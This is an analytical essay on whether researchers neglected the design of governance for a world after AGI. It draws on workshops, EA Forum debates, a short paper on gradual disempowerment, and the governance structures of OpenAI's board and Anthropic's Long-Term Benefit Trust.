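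This is a more active version of the argument for waiting. People would still leave much of the design to AI, but they would work now to make sure it was good at the job in time. They would start by collecting examples of good reasoning, for instance by paying graduate students in philosophy to rate arguments, and use these to train and test the AI.

Somebody has to grade the answers, and that is difficult. A computer can check whether a mathematical proof is valid, but there is no such check on a constitution for a society that doesn't exist. MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise that correct answers are hard to find in this field and that few people are good judges of them. An AI trained on the preferences of philosophy students might become very good at writing constitutions that those students like, whether or not the constitutions would work well.

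Some parts of the job are easier to grade. Researchers could take a sound charter, remove an article that another depends on, and see whether an AI notices. They could also give it historical constitutions with the names disguised and ask which ones failed and why. Tests like these would usefully measure whether an AI can find defects in a draft, but not whether it can choose well between two drafts without obvious defects.

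*How should we navigate explosive AI progress?* still lists what a great post-AGI future might look like among Forethought's current interests. But Forethought's newest publications in mid-November 2026 were a podcast about American dominance of space launches and an essay on how AI models benefit from extra computation.

### Workshops and short papers

Other people tried to build a field by bringing researchers together. Duvenaud and colleagues organised a series of workshops, starting with the one in July 2025 at which MacInnes and Patell debated whether competition between states erodes welfare. That first workshop broadened the question. Participants from law, economics, political science and machine learning looked for "civilizational equilibria", states of society that could last after AGI.

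The Schwartz Reisman Institute lists 13 talks from that day, with just over two hours of recordings. Several were about institutions. Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation discussed how democracies could adapt, for example by using AI delegates. Kirthana Singh Khurana, a legal scholar, compared companies to AI systems, since both need outside constraints to make them serve the public. Audience members suggested studying how people have corrected misbehaving companies. That is a manageable project with many historical cases, although companies have so far depended on human staff.

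Ten of the 13 recordings last eight minutes or less, which is enough time to explain an idea but not to present a design and let others look for its weaknesses. The organisers published the recordings and a summary, which make the ideas easy to find but don't develop them.

A second workshop, with governance, culture and economics in its title, followed in San Diego on 3 December 2025, alongside the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Korinek's lecture on how AI could make labour plentiful came out of it. The third met in Berkeley in May 2026. According to the *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, its speakers were to include Samuel Hammond on "Post-AGI Statecraft" and Paul Christiano on what a typical, reasonably good future might look like. Three meetings in less than a year are a sign of growing interest, and they gave people from different disciplines a reason to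 prepare work on the subject.

A separate group, P-AGI, held its *Post-AGI Science and Society Workshop* at another machine-learning conference, ICLR, in Rio de Janeiro on 26 April 2026. The workshop focused mostly on which scientific research would still matter once AGI was widely available, but it also invited proposals for governing general-purpose AI. Its *Call For Papers* limited submissions to four pages plus appendices and planned no published proceedings, so that authors could publish the same work elsewhere later. This format makes it easy for newcomers to try the subject. It is less useful to researchers who need publications to get a job, and four pages are too few for a charter and an explanation of how its articles depend on each other.

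*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026), a short workshop paper, argues that governments will attend to visible crises, neglect slower dangers, and increasingly hand decisions to AI because human deliberation is slow. Officials would then lose the expertise they need to take those decisions back. In Sahoo's simulation, the handover becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years. Giving people ways to contest decisions, and reserving some attention for important but unexciting problems, delays that point to 25 to 35 years.

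Sahoo also proposes remedies that a designer could put in a charter. Prevention agencies would have budgets that only a supermajority could change, and some major decisions would always require human deliberation, even if AI could make them faster. Sahoo accepts that this would be inefficient but considers it necessary to keep people able to govern.

The mechanism is plausible, but the dates depend on the model's assumptions. Much simpler assumptions give similar dates. Suppose officials' ability to govern cannot recover once it falls to 40% of its present level. If it declines by 5% a year, it reaches that point in about 18 years. If safeguards slow the decline to 3% a year, it takes about 30 years, and if training replaces all the lost skills, it never falls that far. Researchers could start estimating these rates now by testing how well officials in departments that already rely on AI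 can still do the work without it.

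## Good research judgement or a blind spot

Several of the attempts since 2022 produced work that others could criticise, so perhaps researchers should have made them years earlier. That depends on what early attempts would have achieved and what the researchers did instead.

### The case that researchers chose well

On one view, people in AI governance worked where they could make progress. The field was small, so writing a constitution for an unknown world would have taken people away from working on rules for existing AI companies. Dafoe expected early blueprints for international control to fail, and Muehlhauser doubted that the field had learned much from several years of work on long-run strategy.

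A political science student starting a doctorate at Georgetown University made a more general argument on the Effective Altruism Forum. Comparing ways political scientists could do good, the student was pessimistic about designing new institutions from principles, because many scholars had worked on the subject since Hobbes and few people in power wanted a bold redesign of democracy. In a comment, the student called working backward from a moral theory to an ideal institution "both crowded and low-leverage". The student thought it would be better to study how institutions work in practice and then judge them by several ethical standards.

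The objection that the field was crowded is true of political philosophy, but hardly anyone had tried to apply political philosophy to AI. The objection that the work had low leverage is more serious, although one of the student's own examples counts against it. In quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl has promoted, people buy votes from a fixed budget of credits, and n votes on one issue cost n² credits. A legislator with 100 credits can cast nine votes for a favourite bill, but that costs 81 credits and leaves only 19 for everything else. Legislators in Colorado used the system in 2019 to rank spending bills, which is a modest use but shows that a design derived from theory can reach a legislature.

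An economist who replied to the student gave a different reason why good topics go unstudied. In the economist's experience, doctoral students pay close attention to what the academic job market rewards, and their advisers reinforce this. Topics that would damage a career therefore stay neglected, and some are fairly easy to make progress on.

### The case for a blind spot

Rory Gillis, who wrote several posts on ideal governance for the same forum in 2022, answered three charges against it.

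One objection to research on ideal governance was that it is dangerous, because a single ideal leaves no room for different ways of living, or because people who believe in a perfect future will excuse terrible means of reaching it. Gillis replied that a designer can specify institutions without telling anybody how to live, and can treat an ideal as open to revision. Karnofsky had once polled people on several imaginary utopias, and one built around personal freedom did much better than less liberal ones. A reader pointed out that this utopia also promised everyone enough money to afford whatever they wanted, which may have been much of its appeal.

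Another objection was that ideals demotivate people by reminding them how far away a good society is, and that fear of catastrophe may motivate them more. Gillis thought that people respond to different things, and that some would work harder for a future they could picture. This is plausible, but it is a stronger argument for writing a few good visions than for a research programme.

The most important objection here is that ideal theories don't help people decide what to do. Gillis's best reply uses a 2021 World Economic Forum report that described several good economic futures with AI. In one, machines take over the dull jobs and people keep the fulfilling ones. In another, machines do all the work. Someone who prefers the first future should support AI that works alongside people, while someone who prefers the second has more reason to support a universal basic income. The choice of ideal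 therefore affects what people should do now, even if they never reach it.

The reader who had commented on Karnofsky's poll agreed that somebody should probably work on ideal governance, but wrote that Gillis had not shown that one more researcher would do more good there than in applied policy. Gillis agreed that this was the next thing to discuss. So the posts rebut the view that nobody should do such research, which few people held, but don't settle how many people should do it.

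MacAskill wrote in his Forethought essay on viatopia that almost no one had described a good society after superintelligence, although some of the world's largest companies were racing to build superintelligence. Company leaders had promised abundance, better education and cures for disease. MacAskill considers this far from a complete vision, because AGI would transform society, not merely make it richer and healthier.

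He lists a few exceptions. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom asks how life could have meaning once nobody needs to work. Drexler's "Paretopia" is a future in which nearly everyone gets far more of what they want by cooperating, so securing abundance matters much more to most people than winning a larger share of it. This is close to the positive vision Dafoe wanted in 2018. But someone could accept all of Bostrom's and Drexler's arguments and still not know who should control the AI systems that produce the abundance.

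Duvenaud told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that speculation by experts is "undersupplied, maybe because it looks relatively amateurish". His explanation resembles the economist's. An expert's reputation rests on careful claims, so a rough guess about 2050 can damage it more than it would an amateur's, even when the expert's guess is more useful. Duvenaud hoped his workshop would make people realise that there was still basically no plan, but worried that it would instead suggest that experts were already dealing with the problem.

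### The cost of looking strange

One of Gillis's readers argued that such research might harm the reputation of the whole field. Nearly any detailed theory of government after transformative AI will sound weird, because the world it describes would be weird. A medieval European who heard about a country with no divinely appointed ruler, where peasants could read and everyone relied on lending at interest, would have wondered how it kept order or escaped God's punishment. AI governance already struggled to be taken seriously. Journalists might ridicule a paper on the ethics of a digital civilisation, and potential collaborators might then also avoid the people working on data protection or arms races.

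Gillis answered that questions about the nearer future, such as the future of work, are not so odd. The reader replied that GovAI and the Legal Priorities Project were already doing such work. Once researchers consider the long run, even the future of work raises the question of whether digital workers should be legal persons. Gillis conceded that the original post had not taken the problem seriously enough.

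The concession was right, but a question can be embarrassing without being hard to answer. If researchers stayed away out of embarrassment, we can infer little from their absence about whether they would have made progress. They may still have been wise to stay away, since a young field with little credibility has to choose which questions to risk it on.

Studying ideal governance after AGI has probably become less risky for a researcher's career since 2022. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from Anthropic's public offering document. A law professor can now write about who should control such a company without seeming eccentric, but voting rights for copied minds are still a risky subject for someone who needs a job.

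### What each view predicts

If questions about ideal governance were intractable, funded attempts to answer them should have stalled too, but if people had merely neglected the questions, those attempts should have produced usable results.

Forethought's record doesn't neatly fit either prediction. It had money and freedom, and it produced a treaty specific enough for a reader to find a gap in the voting rules, but then work stopped. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it stopped for lack of people or lack of progress.

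Prizes had more limited results. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute held a contest for hopeful and plausible accounts of a world with AGI in 2045. The winning entry, *Improved Governance on the Critical Path to AI Alignment by 2045* (Wagner, 2022), describes governments that make much better decisions. Some use futarchy, in which people vote on goals and betting markets identify the policies most likely to achieve them. Others use liquid democracy, in which voters can lend their votes to people they trust. Countries copy these reforms to grow as fast as their rivals, and civilisation becomes wiser as a result, recognises the danger from misaligned AI and cooperates to solve the problem.

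This is fiction, but it depends on countries copying institutions that help their rivals grow, a claim researchers could start checking now. Competition also drives MacInnes's model, where it can spread harsh institutions if those compete best. Wagner's happier result requires good collective decisions to be a winning advantage. The contest paid for an interesting hypothesis but didn't fund a test of it.

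Neither example had a user with a deadline. AI companies did, because they had to choose a structure before they could take investors' money.

### OpenAI's board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In March 2019, seven months after Dafoe published his agenda, it created a subsidiary that could take investment but capped the returns, at 100 times the investment for the first investors. If a $10 million investment grew to $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the non-profit would get the rest. The non-profit's board controlled the subsidiary and was supposed to put its mission, AGI that benefits all of humanity, ahead of profit.

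No government wanted a charter for AGI in 2018, but OpenAI was about to write one. Karnofsky, who later called for a literature on institutional design, was on its board from 2017 to 2021.

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and the staff, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days the board agreed to reinstate Altman, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

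The board had every formal power it needed. The employees had no vote, but they could leave together. Many were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and a collapse would have wiped out that sale. Staying was attractive if most colleagues stayed and nearly pointless if they left, so "everyone stays" and "everyone leaves" were both stable outcomes. By signing a public letter, employees showed one another that everyone was likely to leave. The board gave them little reason to expect everyone to stay, since it explained its decision vaguely and named two interim chief executives in three days.

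A researcher could have foreseen much of this in 2019. By the same reasoning, a formal veto is worth little against a state that can build AGI alone. One simple remedy would have been to require the board to prepare a successor and a full written explanation before removing a chief executive.

Another remedy is to add a sentence to the charter that sets a deadline for filling vacant board seats. Three directors had left earlier in 2023 without being replaced, which shrank the board from nine members to six. Four votes are a majority of six but not of nine, so the removal might have failed on a full board. Whether or not that would have been better, such a decision shouldn't depend on when directors resign.

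Better rules might not have changed the result. The staff would still have had shares to protect, and Microsoft would still have had a reason to hire them. The people who approved the rules might also have rejected any that made the board strong enough to win.

The cap on returns did not last either. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it would change to ordinary shares. Altman said that the cap had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many AGI companies. That October the non-profit received about 26% of the restructured company and kept the power to appoint and remove its directors.

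OpenAI's decision to drop its profit cap is some of the best evidence that researchers were right to wait. OpenAI had designed the cap for one possible future and abandoned it when a different one seemed to have arrived. The cap also resembled the early commitment to share wealth that Dafoe recommended. Investors accepted it when large profits seemed remote, but it didn't last once those profits looked real. Dafoe's argument explains why people will sign such a commitment, but its designers also have to work out who will enforce it.

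### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's founders, who had worked at OpenAI, chose a different structure. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five trustees with experience in areas such as AI safety and national security. The arrangements insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company so that they can weigh the public's interests alongside the stockholders'.

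Lawyers who helped design the trust called it a "modest experiment" in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), 20 days before OpenAI's board removed Altman. They explained that, as a failsafe against bad trustees, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise over time, because the need for commitment would increase as the technology became more powerful. This kind of adaptive rule suits an uncertain future, and practising lawyers wrote it for a client who needed it.

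The structure also had a problem with vacancies. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post from early October, counts seven seats on the board, four of which the trust fills. One of the trust's directors had resigned in May, and nobody had replaced him. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders. The chief executive, one of the stockholders' three, could normally break a tie. So for about five months the trust's directors could not outvote the others, even though the trust was entitled to choose a majority. The trustees could have ended this by appointing a replacement, but a better rule would not have relied on them to do it promptly.

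Anthropic changed the structure when it went public. The table draws on Lichtenberg's and Popular AI's accounts of the October filing, the latter in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026).

| Who holds the shares | What the shares control | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The trust (one Class T share) | Election of most directors | No authority over daily management or strategy |
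| The seven founders, through a jointly owned company (one Class F share) | 50.1% of the vote on most other matters | Expires once fewer than three founders have remained in that company for 90 days |
| Employees (Class E) | Votes on certain protections | No say on ordinary matters |
| The public and others (Class A) | The other 49.9% | Generally cannot change any outcome |
| Strategic partners (Class N) | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Become Class A shares if sold to an unaffiliated buyer |

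The founders vote their share by majority. If they can't agree, its votes follow those of the Class A holders. At least four founders have to agree to use their 50.1% while all seven remain, but two are enough if only three remain. So the arrangement concentrates power as founders leave, until it suddenly ends. A drafter could avoid this by always requiring four founders to agree, or by reducing the share's votes with each departure.

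Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders will largely run the company for as long as the share lasts, and that they can overrule the trust with the employees' support. To him, the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Anthropic's employees have a defined vote, which is at least clearer than the situation at OpenAI, where staff turned out to have the decisive say in 2023 although no document gave them one.

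According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms once the founders' share expires. Replacing a majority through ordinary elections would then require winning two of them, about a year apart. This would slow both a hostile takeover and the removal of bad directors through elections, and AI may change a lot in a year.

Power outside the charter also matters. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic kept about $117 billion from its share sales in November. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers financing to help pay for it, bought about $1 billion of the stock. Google invested about $10 billion and has agreed to provide another $10 billion if certain conditions are met. Suppliers on this scale can have influence without votes. Microsoft, for example, had no seat on OpenAI's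 board when it offered jobs to the entire staff.

Researchers could have found all the defects in both companies' rules without forecasting AGI. They could also have studied older companies with a mission to protect. Foundations have controlled Danish companies such as Carlsberg for generations. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) takes its title from an ice-cream maker that kept an independent board to guard its social mission when Unilever bought it in 2000. In 2021 the company said it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, and Unilever later sold the Israeli business over the board's objections. By November 2026, in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) was discussing with the Harvard law scholar Roberto Tallarita how a company could make a safety commitment last when it conflicts with profit, a question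 whose answer OpenAI could have used in 2019.

The companies could have made such research easier, since some questions are intractable only because the people with the relevant documents won't publish them. When loops wrote, neither the agreement that governs the trust nor the voting agreement it had apparently joined was public, so an outsider couldn't check how stockholders might dissolve the trust.

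### From a company to a society

The record of AI companies supports the blind-spot view for company governance, where researchers had methods and precedents to work from and people were waiting for answers. It is weaker evidence for that view when the subject is the government of a whole society, because companies rely on things that a post-AGI government might lack.

A company is subject to a legal system. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could negotiate over OpenAI's restructuring because state law protects charitable assets. If a world authority broke its charter, no higher legal authority could enforce the charter.

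People can also leave a company. OpenAI's employees prevailed because Microsoft would hire them and OpenAI needed them. The citizens of a world state would have nowhere to go, and AI might have made their labour unnecessary. The threat of leaving could weaken inside AI companies first. In his slides *Navigating the AGI Reckoning*, the philosopher Lazar says that Anthropic's engineers already barely write code themselves. If a company could replace its staff with its own systems, a threat by 700 people to resign would put much less pressure on it.

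A company's founders can also choose a purpose and hire people who share it. A society includes people who disagree about its purpose, so ranking its possible charters raises disputes about values that a company can partly avoid.

Some results from research on company boards should still apply to governance after AGI, because any institution has to fill vacancies, replace leaders and decide who may amend its rules. If one company built AGI well before its rivals, its internal rules might become the rules for everyone else, as in MacAskill and Hadshar's scenario of a project that grows into a world government. Research on company boards would then be the most direct preparation.

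### Work under other names

A third view is that the field looks emptier than it was, because political philosophers and democratic theorists did some of the work without calling it ideal governance.

*A Roadmap for Governing AI* (Allen, Hubbard and colleagues, 2024) is a good example. It argues that AI governance should aim at human flourishing, not only react to harms. Its standard is "power-sharing liberalism", a theory of justice that the political philosopher Danielle Allen developed before applying it to AI. The theory requires strong political equality and institutions that include everyone. The paper derives six tasks for governments from it. These include familiar tasks, such as blocking bad actors and reducing harm, and tasks that follow from the positive aim, such as steering AI towards public goods and strengthening democracy's capacity to steer technology.

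This is close to what Dafoe meant by values and principles, and it shows that a theorist can derive tasks for an existing government from an ideal. But Allen and colleagues wrote mainly about the AI of 2024, and doubted that truly intelligent machines were close. One of the tasks they set for government is to maintain human mastery over new capabilities. Researchers studying post-AGI institutions also have to consider what to do if that mastery becomes partial, or if some of the machines deserve rights.

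Lazar comes closer to the post-AGI period. His laboratory studies what he calls "post-AGI political philosophy", or how AGI will change what people owe one another. Like Dafoe, he sees a conflict between security and autonomy, since centralising authority might avert the worst dangers of AI but weaken liberal democracy. He looks for safe ways to decentralise, including AI agents that advocate for their users and defend their basic rights instead of serving the platforms that run them.

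He is less interested in how governments should prevent AI from killing everyone. He thinks this is feasible but likely to go wrong, and that it is mostly a matter of implementation and political will, so not very interesting for a philosopher. This suggests one reason why work under other names left a gap. Philosophers may see the design of a shutdown authority as a practical detail, while policy researchers may see the society that comes afterwards as philosophy. Somebody still has to decide how many votes it takes to shut down a project and who can dismiss the voters.

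The early years also had no large hidden literature, judging by what Tallberg and colleagues found in 2023. The third view is more convincing as an account of who could do the work now. Lazar argues that the best way to test an understanding of something is to build a better version of it, and that AGI makes new kinds of institutions possible. A theorist of democracy could test his proposal for user advocates by giving such agents to the members of a real association for a year and seeing whether the members without money or connections gain any influence over its decisions.
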